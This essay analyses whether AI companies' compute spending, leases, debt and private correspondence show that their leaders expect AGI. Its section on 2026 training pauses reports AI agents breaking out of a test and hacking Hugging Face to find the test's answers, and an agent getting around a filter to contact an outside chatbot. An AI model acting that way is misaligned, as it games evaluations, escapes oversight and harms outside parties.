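| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
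| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known account of this gap in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that a simple design, trained with ever more data and compute, will behave more and more intelligently without further breakthroughs. Gwern described GPT-3 as a start-up's bet on a true idea that others had missed. He thought Google Brain was too focused on practical results to make such a bet, and that DeepMind expected to need many specialised components modelled on the human brain.

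Records from the time support much of this. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019, it explained that it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and talent. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei, published measurements of how a language model's error falls as training compute *C* grows:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, but it concerned errors in predicting text, so a company still had to believe that slightly better predictions would add up to useful abilities. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* notes that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a visionary who pioneered the GPT-3 project, and he still calls himself one of the most optimistic people about how fast AI will improve. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI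 scientist, drew the opposite conclusion in October 2020, when he compared trying to reach intelligence by scaling up language models to trying to reach the Moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes.

Lack of money can't explain why others waited. GPT-3's final training run cost about $5 million by outside estimates, or 0.02% of the $26 billion that Alphabet spent on research and development in 2019. DeepMind didn't lack chips either. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, used about half as much training compute as GPT-3 later did.

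Other explanations are more convincing. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then at Google, has said that Google's Brain laboratory gave its researchers credits to bid for chips, so anyone who wanted a very large training run had to persuade many colleagues to pool their credits. Google could have employed many believers and still not trained a model like GPT-3. It also had a search business and a reputation to protect, but these were stronger reasons not to release such a model than not to train one.

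Publication dates also exaggerate the gap. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but kept it private for another year. Google and Microsoft had trained models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared. The main difference was that OpenAI was willing to train a model ten times the size of their largest before anyone had shown that it would work.

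This disagreement was also more about method than about AGI. DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI in 2010, five years before OpenAI existed, and one of them, Shane Legg, had long given even odds of human-level AI by the late 2020s. Classifying leaders by their stance on AGI would have put both laboratories in the same group and missed this difference. The case is also memorable partly because the bet succeeded. OpenAI made large bets on robotics as well, and it closed that team.

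After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, executives could see what large language models could do, so they needed much less faith to approve a large training run. If leaders' beliefs about AGI lead companies to invest differently today, the difference is more likely to be in research whose results are still uncertain than in the size of their language models.

### Training tasks made by hand

In a December 2025 essay, Patel argued that AI labs' research spending didn't fit well with forecasts that AGI was imminent. The labs were paying specialist firms to build practice environments in which models learn tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. People don't need a separate course for every such task, because they learn on the job. Patel reasoned that if AI systems will soon be able to do the same, there is no point in training these skills in beforehand, and that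 if they won't, AGI isn't close.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, though Epoch calls this estimate somewhat speculative.

A leader who expects a general learner soon might still buy environments as a hedge. Suppose $1 billion of environments brings in $2 billion of extra sales over two years, unless a general learner arrives first and makes them worthless. Buying them is then profitable on average if the chance of such an early arrival is below 50%. The purchase is therefore evidence that a leader isn't nearly certain a general learner will arrive almost immediately, but a leader who expects one to arrive in three or five years would readily buy them.

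Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that post-training was repeating the history of pretraining. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and models trained on a broad sample of the internet did much better. He expects practice on a wide enough range of tasks to produce general skill in the same way, so developers would not need to build a training environment for every job.

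If Amodei is right, training in each new environment should also improve performance on tasks outside it, and laboratories should eventually need fewer environments for each new occupation. If they have to keep buying new sets of environments for each occupation, Patel's reading becomes more convincing. The size of the budget doesn't show which of them is right, since a laboratory would spend heavily in either case.

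### Advertising and video

Critics have made a similar argument about consumer products. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos. The next month, computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company that expected its technology to soon run much of the economy would not bother to sell ads alongside such clips. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, an idea Altman had called a last resort in 2024.

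Altman replied to critics of Sora that OpenAI needed capital, and that nearly all of its research effort still went towards AGI. The need for capital is clear from Zitron's figures, which show an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* describes OpenAI's advertisements as a way to fund the high cost of developing AI.

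ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million subscribe, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. If OpenAI earned $10 a year from each of the other 850 million, it would collect $8.5 billion, about as much as Epoch AI estimates it spent on research compute in 2025. A leader who expects AGI in three years still has to pay for research until then, so leaders would want this money whether or not they expect AGI soon.

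The part of Altman's reply about research effort is harder to check, because work on a video model also counts as research and can take up a great deal of that effort. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for the version of Sora that OpenAI released in 2024 ranges from a tenth of the low estimate for GPT-4o to twice the high estimate. At MiniMax, one video model took about 40% of the compute for final training runs. OpenAI presented Sora in 2024 as a step towards simulating the physical world, which would make it part of the path to AGI, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to describe it that way because it had a video product to promote.

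The critics' argument about video is stronger than their argument about advertisements, because video competes with other research for chips, whereas advertisements mostly bring in money. In 2026 OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, and its leaders signalled a tighter focus on products for developers and businesses. A believer in AGI who wanted the chips for more important research would have made the same choice as a sceptic who saw that business customers paid better.

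### Training pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, laboratories stopped some training for reasons unrelated to demand or timelines. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, while looking for the test's answers (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). The company then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

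OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The pause covered training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they used tools. The company said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and it also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. Its share prospectus also discloses that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

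The leaders' other decisions suggest that they remained confident about AGI despite the fall in training. OpenAI announced progress towards automating its own research nine days after restarting its largest run, and it kept its target date for full automation. Anthropic continued to sign contracts for compute.

A pause also saves little money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that is for research, two weeks of research compute cost roughly $1 billion. OpenAI would owe its suppliers most of that whether or not it used the chips. It could move some of the chips to other work, and the August pause covered only part of its training.

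Pausing shows that a leader thinks current systems can do serious harm, but not necessarily that they believe in AGI, since a sceptic would also face legal and commercial problems if an agent hacked another company. The share of compute that goes to safety research might be a better sign of how seriously a leader takes more powerful systems. In a sample week of July 2026, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research. That is small for a company that warns investors of existential risk, but safety work may depend more on people than on chips.

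### The automated researcher

OpenAI's plan to automate AI research is the clearest example of a use of compute that makes sense mainly to someone who believes in AGI. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of having an "intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely at these goals.

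On 6 September 2026 the company said it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Savings on salaries alone would hardly justify the cost. Running 300,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each costs about $5.3 billion. OpenAI's research and development expenses in 2025, excluding payments to Microsoft, were $8.6 billion, which covered other suppliers as well as staff. The system would have to replace about 60% of those expenses to pay for itself through savings. The investment is far easier to justify if it makes AI improve faster and if faster improvement is worth a great deal.

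In his December essay, Patel found it implausible that laboratories could use today's laborious methods to build an automated researcher, which would then discover how to make AI learn the way people do. Even if he is right, OpenAI's leaders could still be acting on the expectation that it will work.

A sceptic could approve part of the plan, because OpenAI could sell a system that does several days of technical work to customers who write software, even if it never reached the second goal. Competition is also a factor, since Anthropic plans to use AI to improve AI too. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus includes the risks that flaws could pass undetected from one model to the next and that new models could arrive faster than the company can test them.

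A leader who expected progress to stall would fund a tool the company could sell, but would have little reason to reserve hundreds of thousands of chips for research that customers never see. The evidence would therefore be stronger if OpenAI published how much compute it devotes to automated research and how much of that also improves the products it sells.

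## What contracts, debt and accounting reveal

When a company arranges computing capacity, it also decides who will lose money if customers don't come. It may own the equipment or rent it, and commit for two years or 20. Protection against an outcome usually costs money, so whether a company buys it is evidence of how likely its leader thinks that outcome is.

Suppose a company can rent a data centre for 15 years at $10 billion a year, or at $13 billion a year with the right to leave after five years. The flexible contract costs $45 billion more if demand lasts, but $85 billion less if demand collapses after five years and the company leaves. It is worth choosing only if the chance of a collapse is above 45/(45 + 85), or about 35%. Assuming the company could not find another tenant, a leader who signs the fixed contract therefore seems to put the chance below 35%, though this is a belief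 about demand for computing rather than about AGI.

| Choice | Someone who expects AGI within a few years would prefer | A sceptic would prefer | Ordinary reasons that blur the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own or rent | Owning, so that no landlord can raise the price of scarce capacity | Renting, and leaving when the lease ends | Renting takes less cash at the start |
| Length of contract | Long, starting as early as possible | Short, or with a right to leave | Landlords need long leases to borrow against |
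| Who pays if demand fails | Carrying the risk in return for a lower price | Making customers pay in advance | A company with heavy debts needs its customers' money |
| Other uses of the site | Whatever site is ready first | A site that also suits ordinary cloud services | Cheap land and power are often far from users |

A leader who believes in AGI may still want contracts that the company can exit. Amodei feared that a forecast wrong by a single year could bankrupt Anthropic. The company can leave its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice but can hardly exit its Broadcom leases at all. The same leader signed both, so the difference probably reflects what each supplier would accept.

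### Microsoft's long leases and late chip orders

A lease begins when the landlord hands over the finished building. Until then the tenant pays no rent, and American accounting rules keep the lease off the balance sheet. The tenant reports only the total future payments, in a footnote. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, calculates that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together have about $1.3 trillion of such leases.

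| Date | Microsoft's leases not yet begun |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | $92.7 billion |
| December 2025 | $155.1 billion |
| March 2026 | $196.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $329.1 billion |

The first three figures appear in Wachter and Wachter. The last comes from NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Reports Over $130 Billion In New Data Center Leases*, which adds that some of the leases depend on conditions that had not yet been met.

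The leases run for one to 20 years and start between fiscal 2027 and 2033, according to Barchart's *Microsoft’s Data Center Leases Crossed $100 Billion In Q4*. If they lasted 15 years on average, the rent would be about $22 billion a year. Microsoft's Azure took in more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft must also fill the buildings with chips, but a leader who expected only steady growth in cloud computing could sign these leases.

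Microsoft commits to chips much later than to buildings. At the end of June 2026, $169 billion (87%) of its $194 billion in purchase commitments was due within a year, compared with only 7% for leases, including those already running.

On a July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much (Microsoft, 2026). Amy Hood, the finance chief, answered that processors are the largest cost and arrive fairly quickly, so "if the demand environment changes, you just slow down". Microsoft could also delay construction or use spare capacity for its own software. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier AI developers, which makes it easier to find other uses for a site. Nadella added that everyone in the industry was reading a book about the American railway crash of 1873. He expected ups and downs but thought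 the long-term direction was clear.

A leader who was nearly certain of AGI by 2028 would care less about being free to stop buying chips and more about being unable to get them. Microsoft's arrangement suits someone who is confident about cloud computing but unsure how fast AI demand will grow. It is only moderate evidence against a belief in AGI, because a believer also has a reason to order late and get better chips.

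An accounting change makes Microsoft's recent capex figures harder to interpret. In July 2026 the company began assuming that its data centres and offices last 25 years, up from 15. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers about three quarters or more of a building's life usually counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can now count as an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex, even though the rent is the same. According to BTW Media, this lowered Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion with no change in its plans.

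The accounting change also makes Microsoft's shift in capex from buildings to processors a weaker sign of doubt about the 2030s. Short-lived equipment made up about 75% of capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters, according to udn. In the second quarter, two thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion capex went on short-lived equipment, and $5.6 billion was finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites. Without those leases, the short-lived share would have been about 77%. Accounting alone could therefore explain the latest rise, though not the earlier one from 50%. Microsoft also had $329 billion of leases that had not yet started, so it was clearly still committing money to buildings.

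### Alphabet's trillion dollars of commitments

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations, according to 聯合新聞網. The total is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. Purchase commitments were $811 billion in June, up nearly $500 billion from three months earlier. These commitments cover chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences, according to Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара*, so only part of the money will go on AI.

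About a quarter of Alphabet's June total was short-term, compared with 87% at Microsoft. The difference fits their leaders' stances, since Pichai has given a date for AGI soon after 2030 and Nadella has given none. But Alphabet also supplies chips to other companies, and it needs long contracts of its own to fill an order as large as Anthropic's, whatever Pichai thinks about AGI.

Signed orders could justify much of the rest. Google's cloud customers had agreed to buy $560.8 billion of future services by the end of September, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. A sceptic who trusted those customers could approve about half of Alphabet's commitments on that basis. But Alphabet supports some of the customers itself. More than a third of the quarter's growth in orders came from Crux AI, a company that Alphabet set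 up with Blackstone and has promised up to $10 billion in guarantees.

Alphabet's guarantees may be better evidence of its leaders' confidence than its purchases are. It had $98.5 billion of commitments that it would have to meet only in certain circumstances, such as a partner failing to pay the rent on a data centre. Leaders who are more confident of demand will expect guarantees to cost less, because they will think partners are less likely to fail. A $10 billion guarantee has an expected cost of $200 million if a leader sees a 2% chance that the partner will fail, and $2 billion if the leader sees a 20% chance.

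Some of this money supports partners who order power equipment for Google's data centres. Alphabet's maximum liability was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to the note on *Commitments and Contingencies* in its accounts, and the guarantees ran only until August 2026. By late 2026 the maximum liability had grown to $16.2 billion, and the guarantees ran until January 2049. A sceptic would find these guarantees fairly safe to give, because Alphabet may receive assets if it has to pay, and any large consumer of electricity can use generators and transformers.

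Alphabet has made a riskier promise to some customers, who can sell Google's AI chips back to it at a price fixed in advance. It could have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of equipment, and it will bear the loss if newer chips make this equipment obsolete. But the sum is small for Alphabet, and it may have needed to make the promise to win customers from Nvidia.

### Oracle plans to build less

Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028. By then it plans to have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity. It has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*.

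A leader who expected AGI around 2030 would probably not want to slow construction two years earlier. Oracle seems instead to plan to finish the capacity its customers have ordered and then collect payments for its use. It forecasts revenue of more than $225 billion in fiscal 2030, up from about $90 billion in fiscal 2027. That is growth of about 36% a year, very fast for an old software company but far below the pace Amodei has described.

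Oracle may also have had little choice. It owed about $125 billion in August 2026, held $36 billion in cash and depended heavily on OpenAI, which was losing money. Its shares rose by more than 8% after the announcement, so it had reason to promise restraint even if its leaders wanted to build more. The promise about 2029 isn't binding, and Oracle spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 after planning to spend $50 billion.

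Oracle has passed part of the risk to its customers. It planned up to $95 billion of capex for fiscal 2027 but expected customers to repay up to $25 billion of that, according to CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*. Most of its new orders that spring were large AI contracts in which the customer had paid for the servers in advance, according to NDTV Profit's *Oracle Falls After Data Center Costs Overshadow AI Growth*. Customers who prepay take on the risk that the servers won't stay useful. Oracle's own money at risk is therefore closer to $70 billion, so its huge capex relative to revenue is weaker evidence of what Ellison believes.

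Even so, Oracle depends on customers who have yet to pay. It had $638 billion of contracted revenue in June 2026 and expected 46% of it within three years. The other $345 billion or so would arrive later, when the servers bought in 2026 would be several years old.

### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys chips, it records their cost as an expense spread over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation. The table shows how $60 billion of chips would appear in the accounts under two assumptions.

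| | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly expense, years 1 to 4 | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly expense, years 5 and 6 | None | $10 billion |
| Value in the accounts after four years | None | $20 billion |

The company pays $60 billion either way. If it assumes the longer life, its reported profit before tax is $5 billion higher in each of the first four years and $10 billion lower in each of the last two. If it then scraps the chips after four years, it has to record a loss of $20 billion.

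The hyperscalers have mostly chosen longer lives. The next table gives the lives for servers in their accounts as of 2025.

| Company | Useful life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five or six years | Cut from six to five for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | Five and a half years | Raised from five, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four, 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Raised from four, mid-2022 |
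| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five, mid-2024 |

A leader who expects rapid progress should usually expect chips to become outdated sooner. Suppose a new chip rents for $2 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run. If better chips halve its rental price every two years, the rent stops covering the running costs after about four years and eight months. If the price halves every year, that happens after about two years and four months. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last two or three years in practice and that the large technology companies were overstating their profits.

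Amazon's and Meta's choices were the opposite of what their leaders' views on AGI would predict. Amazon shortened the useful life of some equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development, although Jassy gives no date for AGI. In the same month, Meta lengthened the useful life of its chips, which lowered its expected 2025 expenses by almost $3 billion. Six months later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

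A leader who expects AGI can also justify a long useful life for chips. If AI could do the work of a $50-an-hour employee on ten old chips, each chip would earn $5 an hour, and its owner would keep it running however good newer chips were. The 2026 shortage had a similar but milder effect because customers who could not get new chips rented old ones. Fast progress lowers the value of an old chip, but fast-growing demand raises it, so a six-year useful life doesn't show whether a leader expects AGI.

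Contracts can make the owner's expectations matter even less. On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, summarised in StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an analyst asked how the company could write off hardware over six years when its customers' contracts averaged two and a half. Managers replied that most contracts for AI chips already covered the chips' whole useful life. If so, Microsoft will recover its money even if the chips are outdated in three years, as long as the customers can pay.

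### A loan that lasts until 2126

In February 2026 Alphabet borrowed £1 billion through a 100-year bond, at an interest rate of just over 6%. *AI executives are thinking in centuries* (Hoffman, 2026) calls it the first such bond from a technology company since the late 1990s and treats it as a sign that AI executives plan for the very long term.

The bond could also reflect a forecast of explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies with many profitable projects want to borrow more. Both effects push interest rates up. A borrower who expects rates to rise should borrow now at a fixed rate, for the longest term available. The table shows what a £1 billion bond paying 6% a year would be worth if market rates changed soon after the sale.

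| Market interest rate | Value of the bond | Effect on the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | About £1,490 million | Locked into an expensive loan |
| 6% | £1,000 million | None |
| 6.5% | About £920 million | Could buy the debt back for £80 million less |
| 10% | About £600 million | Could buy the debt back for £400 million less |

Someone can expect AI to transform the economy without expecting interest rates of 10%. In Wachter and Wachter's model, further AI booms make growth much faster on average but also much less certain, and uncertainty makes people want safe assets. As a result, the interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point. In that case, Alphabet would gain little on the bond.

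Simpler reasons could also explain the bond. British pension funds and life insurers have to make payments decades from now, and they buy very long bonds to match those obligations. Selling to them lets Alphabet borrow from lenders who might not buy its shorter bonds, and it doesn't have to worry about refinancing this part of its debt. The amount was also less than 1% of Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, and a treasurer who was sure that interest rates were about to soar would have tried to borrow far more on these terms.

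Evidence from the bond market doesn't suggest that investors expected soaring rates either. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. A yield is the return an investor gets by buying a bond at its current price. Long-term yields on both government and corporate bonds fell on average around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had persuaded investors that explosive growth was coming.

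In Andrews and Farboodi's model, such a fall could mean that investors lowered their forecasts of growth or that they came to think extreme outcomes less likely. These outcomes include both human extinction and extreme abundance, because people have little reason to save for a future in which they will be dead or have everything they need. Investors may also have been disappointed because they expected even better AI models. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

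The study is about lenders, and managers at an AI company may know or believe something quite different. A manager who expects explosive growth can profit from issuing a bond like Alphabet's only while lenders don't expect that growth, because once they do, they will demand a higher rate.

### A contract about AGI itself

Microsoft and OpenAI had to value AGI directly because the terms of their partnership depended on it. Under the early terms, Microsoft's rights covered only technology OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The partners later added the $100 billion profit test mentioned earlier.

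OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI. In return, Microsoft accepted OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

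A further revision in April 2026 made AGI matter even less. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, capped at a fixed total, would now continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft kept its rights until 2032, but they were no longer exclusive.

Microsoft's leaders would have had no reason to bargain over the old clause if they had thought AGI impossible before 2032 and had trusted OpenAI not to announce it early. They evidently saw some risk, but they could have feared a false declaration more than AGI itself. If losing access to OpenAI's technology would cost Microsoft $100 billion, a leader who sees a 2% chance of real AGI and a 15% chance of a premature declaration would pay up to $17 billion to remove the clause. A leader who thinks AGI more likely, at 10%, but fully trusts OpenAI would pay only up to $10 billion. The panel of experts dealt with the danger of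 a premature declaration, so it would have been useful to Microsoft even if Nadella thought AGI was decades away.

OpenAI's side of the bargain is more surprising. On the day of the October agreement, Altman announced a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI met that target and AGI soon followed, Microsoft would have access to the resulting models for about four years. A leader confident of this timetable should have demanded an enormous price for that access. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and raise money, and without new investors it could not have paid for the computing power to reach AGI. The two companies also settled all these terms together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for AGI.

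## What leaders said in private and in legal filings

Leaders use speeches and earnings calls partly to win over investors. They have less reason to try to impress when they write to colleagues about whether to spend money, and two American lawsuits have made some of those messages public. Companies that sell shares to the public also have to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it. An outsider can use these records to check what they would infer from the spending alone.

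### Kevin Scott's email about Google

On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates a four-page email about OpenAI. The email emerged from the US government's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024).

In the released version of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admits he dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to win games, but began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version of Google's BERT model, even though it had the design. By then, Google had spent a year putting BERT into its products and starting on larger models. Scott could already see the results in those products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had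 jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He was "very, very worried", and he thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day and told her it explained why he wanted "to do this", meaning invest in OpenAI. In July, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

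Quartz concluded from the email that the partnership probably came out of a fear that Google would dominate AI. The public part of the email supports this, since Scott was worried about the products Google already had and its ability to build better ones. He doesn't mention AGI there, and someone who thought AGI was impossible could have had the same worries.

But redactions hide most of the email, so his silence about AGI is much weaker evidence. Suppose a writer whose real motive was AGI would mention it somewhere in such an email 80% of the time, and a writer with other motives never would. An observer who started with a 50% estimate of an AGI motive and found no mention in the full email would lower that estimate to about 17%. If only a third of the email were visible and the mention could be anywhere in it, the estimate would fall only to about 42%.

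Who submitted the email also matters. Its exhibit number, DX0680, suggests that Google's lawyers introduced it in their defence. The passages about Google's lead would have helped them show that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own slowness.

In a memo from the same month, which partly makes up for the missing text, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Scott warned that Google had used its training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He also wanted Azure to have a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what it needed to build.

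Microsoft and OpenAI's public account of the deal was different. In their joint announcement, Altman said that AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella spoke in similar terms. Anyone relying on it would have overestimated how much AGI mattered to Microsoft's decision. The investment was also less than 1% of Microsoft's revenue that year, so Nadella did not need much confidence in any one forecast to approve it.

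### Why Microsoft refused in 2018 and agreed in 2019

The second lawsuit is Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accuses it of abandoning its non-profit mission and accuses Microsoft of helping. The table draws on court documents that GeekWire examined and on trial testimony.

| Date | What OpenAI wanted | Microsoft's answer | Reasons in the records |
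|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $50 million of computing over three years | Yes | Taking a well-known customer from Amazon, and publicity for Azure |
| August 2017 | 10,000 servers to train an AI system to play the video game Dota 2 | No | Cost |
| January 2018 | A larger partnership | No executive would sponsor it | Little benefit to Microsoft, and doubts about AGI |
| June 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | Yes | Google's lead, and future Azure revenue |
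| January 2023 | $10 billion | Yes | A large projected return |

In January 2018, Nadella told his executives that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. He added that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs, according to Channels TV's *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026). His colleague Scott was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of one.

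Microsoft agreed seventeen months later. The published records show that Scott became alarmed about Google's language models in the meantime, but not that he or Nadella changed their minds about AGI. This is good evidence that rivalry could persuade Microsoft when talk of AGI had not.

OpenAI was also offering much better terms by then. In 2017 it had wanted cheap computing for a game-playing project, whereas the 2019 deal would give Microsoft the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to sell its technology. In July 2019, Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits. A sceptic could therefore have refused the first offer and accepted the second without worrying about Google.

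Competition had not previously persuaded Microsoft to take large losses on OpenAI. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Nadella asked his team why Amazon's cloud business was among the donors and Microsoft wasn't. Jason Zander, a senior Azure executive, turned down the 2017 request because he wanted the publicity but would not take "a complete bath" to get it. In 2018 Scott expected a disappointed OpenAI to "storm off to Amazon in a huff", but he doubted that keeping its goodwill was worth the price. Microsoft evidently would pay only so much out of fear of a rival, which the preemption models described earlier would also predict.

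Microsoft's 2019 decision to invest in OpenAI was also partly a technical bet. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. He was a witness for a defendant and already knew how well those models had turned out, so his account may make the choice look more far-sighted than it was.

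GeekWire points out that these exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side chose to support its claims. His lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft was after profit, so they had good reason to file emails about money and rivals, and little reason to file one in which Nadella sincerely hoped for AGI. Selection is a weaker explanation for Scott's doubts in 2018, because he stated them plainly to colleagues while the decision was still open.

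### Why OpenAI wanted so much computing power

OpenAI's founders also worried about Google, but for a different reason. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to arrive anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He thought the company needed billions a year to matter next to Google and DeepMind.

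OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted more computing power because of Google. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would reach AGI first, so their rivalry with Google depended on taking AGI seriously. Scott feared that Microsoft would lose ground to Google in search and email, a concern that did not depend on any view about AGI.

OpenAI's founders were also trying to win Microsoft's support when they wrote to it, so these private messages to a possible investor deserve about as much caution as a speech. Altman told Nadella in August 2017 that the Dota project would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Musk was talking up AGI breakthroughs while Microsoft was deciding whether to keep giving OpenAI a discount. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that the Dota project was meant to show AI crushing humans, because Musk wanted people to worry about AI's power.

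Scott was trying to persuade his readers too. He wanted the deal, and he may have written about Google because he knew it would worry Nadella more than a forecast of AGI would. If so, the email is weak evidence of what Scott believed, though better evidence of what persuaded Nadella, who approved the money.

### Microsoft's larger bets

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest a further $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft went on to earn much of the profit from them. Nadella was worried about his own partner as well as his rivals. He testified in 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI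 teams had to do without one. To accept that, he had to expect AI to become as big a business as the personal computer, which is a strong belief but much weaker than expecting AGI.

Microsoft also seems to have wanted proof that customers would pay. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see this before they could justify investing as much as $10 billion more. If he reported their position accurately, they would still have needed to expect a lot of growth, because $100 million is only 1% of $10 billion.

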